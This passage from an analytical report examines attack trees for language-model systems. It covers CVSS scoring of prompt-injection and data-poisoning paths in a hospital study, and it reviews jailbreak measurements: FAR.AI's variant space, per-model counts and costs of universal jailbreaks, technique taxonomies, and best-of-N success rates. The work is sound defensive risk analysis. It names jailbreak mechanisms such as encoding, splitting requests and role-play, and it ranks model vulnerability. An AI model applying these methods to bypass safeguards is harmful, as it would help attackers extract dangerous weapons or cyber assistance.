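Each path has preconditions, an execution step and a final impact. For prompt injection, the precondition is control over what reaches the model. An OR gate joins five ways to get this control: stealing a user's login, infecting a user's computer, being a malicious user with a real account, stealing an access key, or intercepting traffic. The execution step is to deliver the harmful instructions, either directly or through something the model consults, such as a translator. A sequential AND gate requires the precondition to be met before the execution step.

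The analyst scores impact only at the root. Stealing a session can lead to bad medical advice or to a leak of records, and is equally difficult either way. Scoring impact at every step would count the same harm more than once on a path, and a branch drawn for one goal could not be reused for another. The split also separates defences that make the system harder to reach, defences that make it harder to exploit once reached, and defences that limit the damage.

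The gates are still easy to get wrong. *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026), a companion study with the same tree for medical procedures, uses an AND gate for the three conditions of a poisoning attack: access to the training data, a scheduled round of training and weak checks on the data. The later paper lists the same conditions with an "or" but then refers to them as if all were necessary. The AND gate makes more sense, since access to training data is no use if nobody is going to train the model again.

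### How the study scores a path

Nagaraja and Bahsi take their numbers from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that security teams use to rate software flaws. CVSS measures how easy a flaw is to exploit by multiplying four factors. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives these weights, for the case where an attack stays within one security domain:

| Factor | Possible values and weights |
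|---|---|
| Attack vector | network (N) 0.85, adjacent (A) 0.62, local (L) 0.55, physical (P) 0.20 |
| Attack complexity | low (L) 0.77, high (H) 0.44 |
| Privileges required | none (N) 0.85, low (L) 0.62, high (H) 0.27 |
| User interaction | none (N) 0.85, required (R) 0.62 |

The exploitability score is 8.22 times the product of the four weights. A step written (N, L, L, N) works over a network, has low complexity, requires an ordinary account, and needs no action from another person. Its score is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84. The highest possible score is 3.89, for (N, L, N, N).

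For each leaf, Nagaraja and Bahsi find a published software flaw that resembles the step and use its four values. If several flaws fit, they take the easiest to exploit. For attacks on language models that have no close match, they adapt the values of a similar flaw. A leaf's score therefore depends heavily on how good the comparison is.

An OR gate takes the highest score among its children, and an AND gate or a sequential AND takes the lowest. This reverses the usual rule for the skill an attack requires, because a high score here means an easy attack. As with skill, the score isn't distorted when the same step appears twice. A path with ten equally easy steps also gets the same score as a path with just one of them.

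On the prompt-injection path, the five preconditions score 2.84, 3.89, 2.84, 2.07 and 2.22, so the OR gate gives 3.89. The execution step and the whole path also score 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi then add 3.60 for the impact on medical procedures and round up to get a final score of 7.5 out of 10.

Across the three goals, 13 of the 15 scored branches come to 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting web traffic, at 5.9, and flooding the system with prompts, at 6.5. Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the clustering to their choice of attacks that work over a network without special access, and to giving each goal one type of serious harm. The OR rule adds to the clustering, because a single child at 3.89, the maximum, gives the whole gate that score.

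The scores are not probabilities either. FIRST's committee designed the formula by sorting combinations of values into severity levels, then adjusting the weights until the scores roughly matched. FIRST's *User Guide* warns that CVSS measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Nagaraja and Bahsi use the exploitability part to approximate likelihood, but mainly to compare options. They caution that two branches with the same score can have very different weaknesses.

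Even the ranking depends on the method, although the same analysts scored the same tree. In the companion study, they rated likelihood from 1 to 5, according to how much technical skill and medical knowledge an attack required. Intercepting web traffic got a 3 and tampering with the model got 2 to 3. With CVSS, tampering got the maximum of 3.89 and interception only 2.22. The companion study emphasized how hard it is to reach a model's weights or training system, whereas the CVSS analysis drew on flaws that let a remote attacker in without an account.

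The structure of the trees is more informative than the scores. Six of the seven branches for disrupting access score 7.5. All seven share one set of preconditions, including weak authentication, missing query limits and input channels that accept unlimited traffic, so better controls on these would affect every branch. Weak authentication and the unlimited channels both score 3.89, so fixing only one of them would leave the set's score unchanged.

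### Comparing defences

Nagaraja and Bahsi compare defences by changing the values at the leaves and recalculating. To model a hospital introducing strong multi-factor login, for instance, they raise the privileges required to steal a user's login from low to high, which lowers that leaf's score from 2.84 to 1.23. Logging and regularly replacing keys leave the scores unchanged, because they limit the damage after an attack but don't make any attack harder.

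This allows for partial defences, unlike the all-or-nothing defence nodes in the previous section. Real safeguards are often partial. When Karagjaur tested 100 jailbreak prompts on Mistral Small 3.1, turning on the model's official safety measure reduced harmful answers from 78% to 70% of the applicable prompts.

The hospital study gives these results for prompt injection. Cost is a rank from 1 (very low) to 4 (high) for the individual controls.

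| Defence | Preconditions | Execution | Path | Final score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Protect against all five preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
| Add prompt guardrails only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Protect against all five and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

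Protecting users' computers removes the easiest precondition, but the attacker can still steal a login or use a real account, both of which score 2.84. Protecting against all five gives the largest reduction. Prompt guardrails achieve most of that reduction and can be cheaper, which makes them attractive to a hospital that can't easily change its infrastructure. For attacks on the orchestrator, controls on the execution step alone lower the path's score to 1.62, the same as protecting everything.

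These figures follow from assumptions about what each control does. Nagaraja and Bahsi assumed, for example, that standardizing the format of prompts raises the complexity of an injection from low to high, but they didn't measure how many injections it stops. The table is useful for finding the weakest part of a path under those assumptions, but a difference between 5.9 and 5.3 is not a measured gain in safety.

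Taking the minimum may also make human approval look less useful than it is. Approval lowers the execution score from 2.22 to 1.62, but the preconditions had already limited the path to 1.62, so the final score doesn't change. Nagaraja and Bahsi see this as an advantage because the method can stop a hospital from paying twice for the same reduction. But if the scores were probabilities of independent steps, the analyst would multiply them, and a reviewer who caught half of the dangerous instructions would halve the attack's chance of success. Nagaraja and Bahsi still recommend approval as a last resort for high-impact actions.

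### When another way in lowers the score

One part of the scoring gives a plainly wrong answer. Nagaraja and Bahsi reason that how an attacker gets in affects how hard the next step will be. A stable foothold makes an injection easier, while one that depends on rare timing makes it harder. They therefore replace the execution step's own complexity score with "low" if more of its preconditions are low than high, and with "high" otherwise, including when there is a tie.

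In one example, an execution step scored (N, L, L, N) has a single easy precondition, scored (N, L, N, N). A second, harder precondition, scored (N, H, N, N), then becomes an alternative to the first.

| | One easy precondition | Harder alternative added |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the preconditions | 3.89 | 3.89 and 2.22 |
| Highest of these | 3.89 | 3.89 |
| Majority complexity | low | high, because of the tie |
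| Execution step | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.84 | 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.44 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.62 |
| Path (the lower of the two stages) | 2.84 | 1.62 |
| Final score with an impact of 3.60 | 6.5 | 5.3 |

The attacker can ignore the new option and do what worked before, so the system can't have become safer. The paper calls the rule for ties conservative, but for a defender it is the opposite, because assuming that an attack is more complex makes the system look more secure.

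The paper's own illustrations show the problem. In one, a path with an easy precondition at 2.8 and a hard one at 1.6 scores 2.1. Deleting the hard option raises the score to 2.8. In another, protecting one of two easy preconditions creates a tie and lowers the execution score, even though the attacker can still use the unprotected one and then carry out the same injection.

A tie is also possible on the full prompt-injection path, where four of the five preconditions have low complexity. If an analyst listed three more with high complexity, the path's score would fall from 3.89 to 2.22 and the final score from 7.5 to 5.9. The analyst could do this without discovering anything new, by dividing "intercept traffic" into four variants, all of high complexity.

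A simple fix is to score each way in separately, using its own complexity for the execution step, and then take the highest-scoring complete route. In the example, the easy route scores 2.84 and the harder one 1.62, so the path stays at 2.84. Adding an option can never lower the result, because the path always takes the highest score. This method gives the same path scores that Nagaraja and Bahsi published for the five rows of the defence table, so the flaw doesn't affect their comparison of defences for prompt injection.

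The mistake in the hospital study is to let options that the attacker doesn't use change the difficulty of the one they do. This doesn't count against attack trees in general either. Under the ordinary rules, adding a child to an OR gate can only raise the gate's score or leave it unchanged. Van hamme and colleagues use the same maximum and minimum without a majority vote, and in their analysis blocking one exit doesn't count as an improvement while easy exits remain.

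After the repair, the example tree still depends on the general assumptions listed in the previous section, such as complete branches and one stable value per leaf.

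## Can the branches list every jailbreak?

When an OR gate evaluates to false, a defender can conclude that the goal is unreachable only if the gate's children cover every way of reaching it. To check whether they do, an analyst has to compare the tree with something outside it.

### Checking a tree against a building

*Is my attack tree correct?* (Audinot, Pinchinat and Kordy, 2017) compares an attack tree with a model of the system. Its example is a building with two rooms and a safe in the inner one. An attacker outside wants to reach the inner room undetected, either through its window or through two locked doors, the second of which has a camera. Eight variables describe each state of the system, including where the attacker is, which doors are locked and whether the camera is on. The attacker's position has three values and the other seven variables have two each, so there are 3 × 2⁷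 = 384 states. The model also lists the possible moves between states, such as unlocking a door with its key.

Each goal in the tree becomes a pair of conditions, one for the starting state and one for the final state. A path through the states achieves the goal if it begins and ends in the right places. The analyst can then compare the paths that achieve a goal with the paths that achieve its children in the way the gate requires. Audinot and colleagues name four possible results:

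- Meet: at least one path achieves both the goal and its children.
- Under-Match: every path that achieves the children also achieves the goal.
- Over-Match: every path that achieves the goal also achieves the children.
- Match: the two sets of paths are the same.

Under-Match is enough for someone who only wants to find a weakness, because it means every attack in the tree works. A defender needs Over-Match, because without it some attacks are missing from the tree. In one version of the example, the inner room also has a window in the roof. The tree covers entry through the ordinary window and through the doors, but both branches assume the roof window is closed. An attacker who climbs in through the roof window reaches the goal without achieving either child, so the tree fails Over-Match.

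For OR gates and sequential ANDs, a computer can check all four properties in time that grows polynomially with the size of the model. For ordinary AND gates, some of the checks have no known fast method. Audinot and colleagues think full Match is usually too much to expect of a tree drawn by hand, since experts tend to start from a few example scenarios. They treat Meet as the minimum.

The check finds that the tree is missing the roof window because the model includes one. If the modeller had forgotten it too, the tree would have passed. The method therefore moves the problem of completeness from the tree to the model. This helps with a building, because someone can read the floor plan or walk round the outside.

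Schneier has no such check and relies on people. He tells the analyst to think of all the attacks against each goal, hand the tree to somebody else who may think of more, and repeat this for several months if necessary. He admits that "there's always the chance that you forgot about an attack", and he calls his own attack tree for a safe incomplete.

### Why a language model has no floor plan

A language model is also a finite system in a narrow sense, because it reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and accepts only a limited number at a time. But a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰ different messages of 100 tokens, so nobody can check them one by one.

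There are too many possible messages to list, and nobody knows how to group them into equivalent states. The model of the building can treat every position in the outer room as one state because an attacker can reach the same doors and keys from each. But two requests with the same meaning can get different replies, which is why disguising a request can work. Grouping messages by meaning would therefore put refused and answered requests in the same group.

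Engineers can still check some of the example tree against the system by finding out whether an output filter exists, whether customers can fine-tune the model, and whether anyone can download the weights. But they can't use the system to list every leaf under the input filter, the model's refusals and the output filter, because most of those leaves are kinds of text.

### Sampling from a hundred million attacks

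Testers can instead try a large number of attacks and count how many work. The most systematic public attempt is FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, from July 2026. FAR.AI collected 67 basic techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums, and sorted them by the part they play in an attack:

- 23 core strategies, which carry the harmful request and can work alone
- 21 augmentations, such as a persona or an appeal to false authority, which strengthen an attack
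- 17 transformations, which change the form of the text or turn it into another medium
- 6 follow-ups, which are fixed messages sent after the model's first reply

A complete attack, or variant, has one core strategy, any selection of augmentations, at most one transformation and at most one follow-up. If every combination made sense, there would be 23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7, or about 6 billion, variants. FAR.AI counted only the valid combinations and found more than 100 million. It left out dynamic methods, which repeatedly query the model and adjust the attack based on its replies. These methods can be especially effective against the best-defended models, but running them on this scale would have cost too much.

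FAR.AI drew 1,000 variants at random from this space, spread evenly over the core strategies. An experienced tester built another 500, also spread evenly, by choosing additions that tend to work in practice. FAR.AI ran both sets on four leading models, using 360 harmful requests divided equally among five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

To save money, FAR.AI first tested each variant on eight requests per domain and kept only those that succeeded on at least half. The next stage used 24 new requests and the same threshold. FAR.AI then tested the remaining variants on all 72 requests in the domain. It called a variant a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of these in at least one domain.

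| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random variants | Among 500 expert variants | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The models rarely gave harmful help when FAR.AI asked for it without a jailbreak. FAR.AI tried each of the 360 requests ten times. Grok complied at least once with 15 of them, Gemini and GPT with one each, and Claude with none. The successes in the table therefore came mainly from the jailbreaks.

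Expertise made a large difference. On Grok, 6.3% of the random variants were universal, compared with 77% of the expert's. On Gemini, the figures were 1.8% and 46%. The model and domain pairs most vulnerable to random variants were also the most vulnerable to the expert's, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairs for Grok and Gemini. This suggests that the expert mostly exploited the same weaknesses more effectively.

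### Techniques that lower the success rate

To see which techniques help, FAR.AI also calculated each technique's marginal lift, which is the success rate of the random variants that include it minus the success rate of those that don't. If variants with a certain persona succeeded 10% of the time and the others 12%, the persona's lift would be −2 percentage points. The comparison is fairly clean because FAR.AI chose the augmentations, transformations and follow-ups independently of one another.

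The five techniques the expert most favoured relative to random selection all had positive lift. Five the expert left out had negligible or negative lift. Lift also varied with the target. Some techniques raised the success rate for both Grok and Gemini in every domain, while others helped in some domains and hurt in others.

An attack tree that lists many techniques can overstate an attacker's options, because some of the 67 techniques make attacks less effective on average. Those techniques may still help in a few combinations.

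### What the dollar figures mean

FAR.AI calculated the $58 figure for Grok by dividing its spending by the number of universal jailbreaks it found. But an attacker needs only one, and many of the 63 may be small variations on the same idea, so FAR.AI also estimated the cost for an attacker who draws variants at random and stops at the first reliable one.

This attacker tries each variant on eight requests and drops it unless it works on at least half. Survivors face 103 requests in all, a number chosen to distinguish a success rate of 75% from one of 85%. The estimated cost is the product of four quantities:

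1. the average price of one attempt
2. the average number of attempts per variant
3. the expected number of variants before the first success
4. a correction for successful variants that share most of their techniques

The quick screen saves a lot of money. If 5% of variants pass it, the attacker makes an average of 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts per variant instead of 103. But correcting for similar variants makes the expected search longer than the raw count suggests, because ten successes that all rest on one idea count as little more than one.

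| Model | Chemical | Biological | Radiological and nuclear | Explosives | Cyber |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | $102 | over $14,200 | $136 | $164 | $206 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $307 | over $14,200 | $393 | $316 | $581 |
| Claude Fable 5 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |

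An attacker who skipped the screen would pay $954 for a cyber jailbreak on Grok instead of $206. FAR.AI's launch statement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), gives a price of $24 for the same jailbreak, apparently using the simple average. All three prices assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. When FAR.AI varied the settings of its calculation, the dollar amounts changed considerably but the models' ranking did not. The figures can therefore be used to compare models, but an analyst shouldn't write $206 beside one leaf and the price of bribing an employee beside another.

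The $14,200 figure has a different meaning from the rest because it comes from tests with no successes. The formula would then give an infinite cost, so FAR.AI substitutes about three successes, the largest number consistent with finding none at 95% confidence. The figure therefore depends on how many variants FAR.AI tested, and a longer search that still found nothing would raise it even if the safeguards hadn't changed. Models that share the figure also can't be ranked by it.

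The biology column may also undercount successful jailbreaks, because the three automated evaluators that decided whether each reply counted as harmful help missed many of them. FAR.AI compared their joint verdicts with human judgements of 600 replies and found that they wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks, including 33% of those in biology. If these misses were spread evenly, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% and fail the 75% test.

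The misses can't be spread quite so evenly. The evaluators missed 27% of real jailbreaks in explosives, so an even spread would cap scores there at 73%, yet FAR.AI found universal jailbreaks in that domain. Filtering probably explains the biology results better, since even without a jailbreak, Grok's and Gemini's services blocked 81% to 100% of biology requests before the model wrote anything. Still, the evaluators' errors make the counts for Grok and Gemini more likely to be too low than too high.

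Nobody knows the evaluators' miss rate for the strongest models. The human reviewers read 100 replies each from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both older than the models in the table, and found no real jailbreaks from which a miss rate could be measured.

### Zero out of 1,000

Finding no universal jailbreak in 1,000 random variants limits how common they can be. If a share p of all variants would pass FAR.AI's test, the probability that 1,000 independent draws all miss them is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.003, so the 95% upper bound on p is 0.30%. A shortcut called the rule of three approximates this bound as 3 divided by the number of draws. The Wilson interval, which FAR.AI uses for its headline chart, is slightly more cautious and gives 0.38%.

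In a space of 10⁸ variants, the upper bounds of 0.30% and 0.38% equal 300,000 and 380,000 variants. FAR.AI's random test of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore consistent with the space containing anywhere from zero to several hundred thousand universal jailbreaks. To bring the bound below 1,000, FAR.AI would have to test about 300,000 random variants and find none that work.

The first screen loses few good candidates. A variant that works on exactly 75% of requests has a 97% chance of succeeding on at least four out of eight. The evaluators' misses are a bigger concern because the bound covers only variants they would have recognized.

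A low success rate among random variants is also less reassuring if attackers don't choose at random. On Gemini, the expert's variants were about 26 times as likely to be universal as the random ones. The expert's 500 failures against Claude and GPT suggest that the combinations an experienced person would try first don't work on these models, but they don't give a bound for the whole space because the expert picked the variants deliberately.

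The 1,000 draws could not include attacks outside the space, such as a dynamic method or a model with altered weights. They could include a completely new technique only if someone had already added it to the 67. The test would also have missed the roof window. FAR.AI acknowledges this limit and describes its standard as a minimum.

### What a sample adds to a list

A sample and a list of branches have different gaps. A list can show that disguised wording is one way past a filter, but a sample can also show whether one disguise in ten works or one in a million. A sample also tests combinations that nobody would have thought to list, and it can show that a technique on everyone's list barely helps an attacker.

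A list can include attacks that are illegal, too expensive or too slow to test. The example tree has leaves for stealing a private model's weights and for searching automatically for wording that works, and FAR.AI's sample contains neither. A branch also helps a defender see what to repair, because it points to a particular filter or weakness in training. Learning that 1.8% of random variants work on a model doesn't give the defender that information.

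Results also depend on where the attacks come from. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws its attacks from public jailbreaking competitions and covers both single messages and multi-turn conversations. Its figures are also newer than FAR.AI's. For models released in November 2026, it reports a 5.7% chance that one attempt gets help with chemical weapons from Gemini 4 Neon, and a 1.4% chance for GPT-6.2 Astra. These rates aren't comparable with FAR.AI's counts, since a single success is much easier to get than a universal jailbreak, but they show that a newer OpenAI model still sometimes provides such help when attacked by competition participants.

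### Three ways of dividing the same techniques

FAR.AI divides techniques by their role in the message, while *SoK*, which covers 272 papers collected up to May 2026, first divides them by the attacker's access. One main branch is for attackers who can only send inputs and read outputs, and the other is for those who can see or change the model's internals. *SoK* then divides attacks by where they intervene and how they search.

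*Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) groups prompts by the mechanism that makes them work, using seven families: impersonation and fiction, privilege escalation, persuasion, cognitive overload, obfuscation, conflicting goals, and data poisoning. The families come partly from earlier classifications and partly from an exercise in which 48 master's students attacked a small Italian and English model for two hours each. The researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations with their categories and refined the categories to fit what the students had done.

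The table compares where four familiar techniques belong in these two classifications and in the example tree.

| Technique | *SoK* | Giarrusso and colleagues | Example tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encode the request | prompt modification | obfuscation | 1.1.1 and 1.2.3 |
| Split the request into harmless-looking fragments | prompt modification | cognitive overload | no exact leaf |
| Put the request in a story | prompt modification | impersonation and fiction | 1.2.1 |
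| Give the model a role | exploiting model vulnerabilities | impersonation and fiction | 1.2.1 |

One classification groups stories with roles and the other separates them, and the same is true of encoding and splitting. The comparison also shows that the example tree has a leaf for getting the answer in pieces (1.3.2) but none for sending the request in pieces. An analyst could stretch "disguise the wording" to cover this, or add a leaf under the input filter.

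Grouping the leaves differently under OR gates doesn't change whether the tree shows an attack is possible. An OR gate over two smaller OR gates is equivalent to one OR gate over all their children, so two trees that combine the same leaves using only OR gates give the same result at the root. In this sense, there is no correct set of branches to discover.

The grouping matters much more when people use branches to describe coverage. A tester who has tried three of the seven families in *Guarding the Guardrails* may have touched only one or two of the branches in *SoK*. In tests of 20 attacks on 11 models, *SoK* also found that leaving out a single method can reverse one category's advantage over another. A defender who ranks branches by average success may therefore get a ranking that depends on which methods each branch happened to include.

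Many techniques also combine several mechanisms, so *SoK* gives each method every label that fits. This is sensible in a catalogue, but in a tree each extra label becomes a repeated leaf, which can distort the costs.

Defenders can also sort jailbreaks without mentioning technique. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, has proposed a CVSS-style rating system. The system grades a jailbreak by how much capability it unlocks, how widely it applies and how easy it is to use. Two jailbreaks from the same branch could get very different grades, and a defender could grade a new jailbreak before anyone had decided which branch it belonged to.

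### Broad branches and changing leaves

A defender of attack trees can reply that a tree needs to contain only the mechanisms behind jailbreaks, not every prompt, because the mechanisms change slowly even though the wording changes constantly. FAR.AI's experience gives this some support. It rewrote the published prompts it collected because developers block well-known wording, and found that the underlying mechanism carries over to a new version. Giarrusso and colleagues trace two general explanations of jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalization, to a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues. The 2026 survey of attacks on agents still sorts techniques in much the same way.

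An analyst updating a tree from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 would also have had to change the values of its leaves, but not its branches. The expert's variants included ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many as Grok 4.3 or more.

In its launch statement, FAR.AI says that every weakness it found belongs to a known class of attack. This is weak evidence that the known classes are complete, because FAR.AI built all its attacks from known techniques. Testing whether the known mechanisms are enough would require collecting attacks from people who hadn't started from a list and counting how many fit none of the existing branches. The students' conversations come closer to this, but the researchers adjusted the categories to fit them, so a good fit is less surprising.

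An analyst can make branches complete by logic alone. In the building example, Audinot and colleagues first divide the goal according to whether the window is open or closed. One of these must be true, so the two branches cover every attack. The same kind of division can cover every jailbreak, including future ones. For example, an analyst can separate attacks that use one message from attacks that use several, or attacks that go through the provider's filters from those that don't.

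But these broad branches are very hard to rule out. A tester can show that a particular encoding no longer works on a particular model. To rule out "attacks that use one message", they would need evidence about every possible message, and even in FAR.AI's much smaller space, a test of 1,000 random variants could miss hundreds of thousands of successes. Broad branches help ensure that somebody is responsible for each part of the problem. A leaf that the defender wants to mark "impossible" needs a description narrow enough to test, and other attacks will then fall outside it.

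## Can one number stand for a technique's chance of success?

Once a leaf is narrow enough to test, a tester can measure its attack success rate, but that rate describes the whole test, not just the technique. The same technique can score close to zero in one test and above 80% in another. An analyst who writes one rate beside the leaf and uses it in the gate calculations is treating it as a property of the technique alone.

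### What a success rate depends on

*SoK* ties each result to the target model, the attack, any defence, the sample of requests, and the judge, which is the person or program that decides whether a reply counts as harmful help. Two results are directly comparable only if all five match, including their settings.

Changing only the target model can greatly change a technique's success rate. In *SoK*'s tests without defences, one automated search for working prompts (leaf 1.2.5 in the example tree) succeeded on 97% of requests against Qwen3-8B, 71% against Ministral-8B and 42% against GPT-5.2. A technique that encodes the request worked on 94% of requests against GPT-4.1 and 68% against Claude Sonnet 4, but at most 36% against Gemini 3 Flash.

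Some attacks use a second language model to write the prompts. When *SoK* changed only this helper in an attack on Qwen3-8B, the success rate ranged from 27% to 61%. The best of the four helpers was Vicuna-13B, which is older and less capable than GPT-5.2, one of the others. Refusals don't explain Vicuna-13B's lead, because neither it nor the worst helper, Qwen3-8B itself, ever refused to write the prompts. The helpers also succeeded on different requests, so an attacker with all four could have reached 88%.

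An attack's other settings can matter even more. In *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026) tested 36 settings of an attack that teaches the model a made-up cipher and then uses it to ask for forbidden help. Against Mistral-7B, the best setting worked on 81% of 100 requests and the worst on none, with an average of 16%. Writing 81% beside "disguise the wording" would be a mistake, because the cipher left all 26 letters unchanged in the six most successful settings. The other 30 settings, which did change letters, averaged 6% and never exceeded 28%.

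A technique's success rate also depends on the requests used to test it. Chu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs*, tested 17 jailbreak methods on 160 requests, and the models answered between 31% and 52% of these without any jailbreak. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found that many of the requests were not clearly forbidden. One asks how adult content creators manage their online presence, and only one of the ten about political activities clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A success rate measured on this set is therefore a poor guide to how often a technique would work on requests for help with a weapon. *SoK* uses a different mix of 100 requests, half that models often answered directly and half that they seldom did.

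A technique's measured success rate can depend as much on the judge as on the model. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reports that translating requests into rarely used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time under a judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% under one that checked whether replies were specific and convincing.

### Repeated attempts

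Testers also allow different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues criticize a comparison in which one method scored 89% and another scored 31% on the same model. For each request, the testers had picked the best of 392 replies for the first method but generated only one reply for the second.

Suppose each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. All N attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This is the fault-tree rule for an OR gate with N identical children. If p is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 98%.

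The formula works for one request at a time, but it can give wrong results when the analyst uses a rate averaged over requests of different difficulty. The table shows three made-up sets of requests that would all score 5% in a single-attempt test.

| Set of requests | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each succeeds 5% of the time | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
| Half succeed 10% of the time, half never | 5% | 32.6% | 50.0% |
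| One in 20 always succeeds, the rest never | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A single leaf with the value 5% predicts 99.4% success after 100 attempts, which is correct only for the first set. In the second set, repeated attempts soon succeed on the easier half of the requests but don't help with the rest. If the average is accurate, ignoring differences between requests always makes the prediction too high. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^N flattens as p rises, so easier requests exceed the prediction by less than harder ones fall short of it.

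Chouldechova and colleagues found the same effect in Llama 2. Over most of the range they tested, making the model's replies more random left the single-attempt success rate at about 20% but raised the success rate within 49 attempts. More requests now had a small chance of success, while many of the easier ones succeeded less often.

The analyst also has to decide what the attacker wants. In the second set, someone who needs help with one request chosen at random has a 50% chance of getting it, however long they try. Someone who would settle for any of ten randomly chosen requests has a 99.9% chance, because they fail only if all ten come from the impossible half.

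### How success grows with attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues sent 159 requests repeatedly, with small random changes to the text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, gave harmful help with 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain words, 41% within 100 altered attempts, and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89% within 10,000 attempts. A prompt that had worked once worked again only about 20% of the time.

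Repetition explains only part of this. On GPT-4o, 500 altered attempts succeeded on 56% of the requests, 22 times as many as 500 repetitions of the plain wording.

The share of requests that still failed shrank much more slowly than (1 − p)^N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced this to differences between the requests. The formula held for each individual request, but the easy requests soon succeed, and a few with a tiny chance per attempt make up most of the remainder. If the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is 50%, and a single leaf with that value gives 99.8% success after nine attempts. The true figure is 90%, because the average failure rate after N attempts is 1/(N + 1).

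An analyst might try to avoid the problem by estimating p separately for each request. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, using 100 attempts per request to predict success within 1,000. The predictions were off by 12 percentage points on average, and every error was an underestimate. A request that succeeds 0.5% of the time has a 61% chance of failing all 100 attempts. The analyst would then estimate p as zero, even though the request has a 99.3% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts.

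Feng and colleagues reduced the average error to 1.7 points by fitting a smooth curve to the difficulty of all the requests together. In their model, the share of failures falls by roughly the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. If 40% of requests still fail after 100 attempts and the factor is 3, about 13% fail after 1,000.

In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the constant factor. In his model, the factor grows slowly with the number of attempts. When he tested the model on five small open models, it predicted results at 10,000 altered prompts from data on 100 or fewer. Both methods assume that attempts are independent, so neither describes an attacker who learns from each reply.

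Both also treat a request that has never succeeded as possibly very hard rather than impossible. That is sensible, since a test can't distinguish the two. By the rule of three from the previous section, 10,000 straight failures still allow a chance of success of about 0.03% per attempt.

Longer tests give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly counts 1% of harmless replies as successes, a request that the model always refuses has a 63% chance of at least one false success in 100 attempts. Hughes and colleagues dealt with this by reading every reply their automated judge flagged. Nguyen and colleagues found that none of 50 plain requests to Llama 2 succeeded in a single-attempt test. They then sent each request 100 times, and their stricter judge found at least one success for 50% of the requests. The figure was about 42% by an informal reading.

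The number of attempts can change which leaf has the higher value. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Feng and colleagues found that random changes to the text did worse on the first attempt than a model trained to write jailbreaks, but overtook it by the fifteenth. After 1,000 attempts, the random changes had a success rate of 93%, compared with 75% for the trained model. An OR gate that took the larger of the two single-attempt rates would pick the wrong technique for a persistent attacker.

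### When the attacker responds to the defence

A leaf's value also depends on which defence the analyst attaches to it. Suppose a technique has two versions, A and B. Without a filter, A works 40% of the time and B 25%. With the filter, A works 2% of the time and B 20%. A tester who tries only A will report that the filter cuts the success rate from 40% to 2%, but an adaptive attacker will switch to B and succeed 20% of the time.

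The burglar who switched from bribery to threats did much the same thing, but bribery and threats were separate leaves, so the OR gate could select the cheaper one. Here both versions belong to one leaf, so the tree has a single number for them.

The leaf should hold the success rate of the best attack available against the defended system. Testers have to search for attacks again whenever the defence changes to estimate that rate. Multiplying the undefended rate by the share of attacks that got past the filter in a test doesn't give the same figure, because that share describes only the attacks in the test.

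Fixed attacks can miss many of a model's weaknesses even before anyone adds a defence. *SoK* reports an average success rate of 4.7% across 16 techniques against GPT-5.2, and most of the fixed rewordings scored close to zero. The automated search, which used feedback from earlier attempts to choose new prompts, scored 42%.

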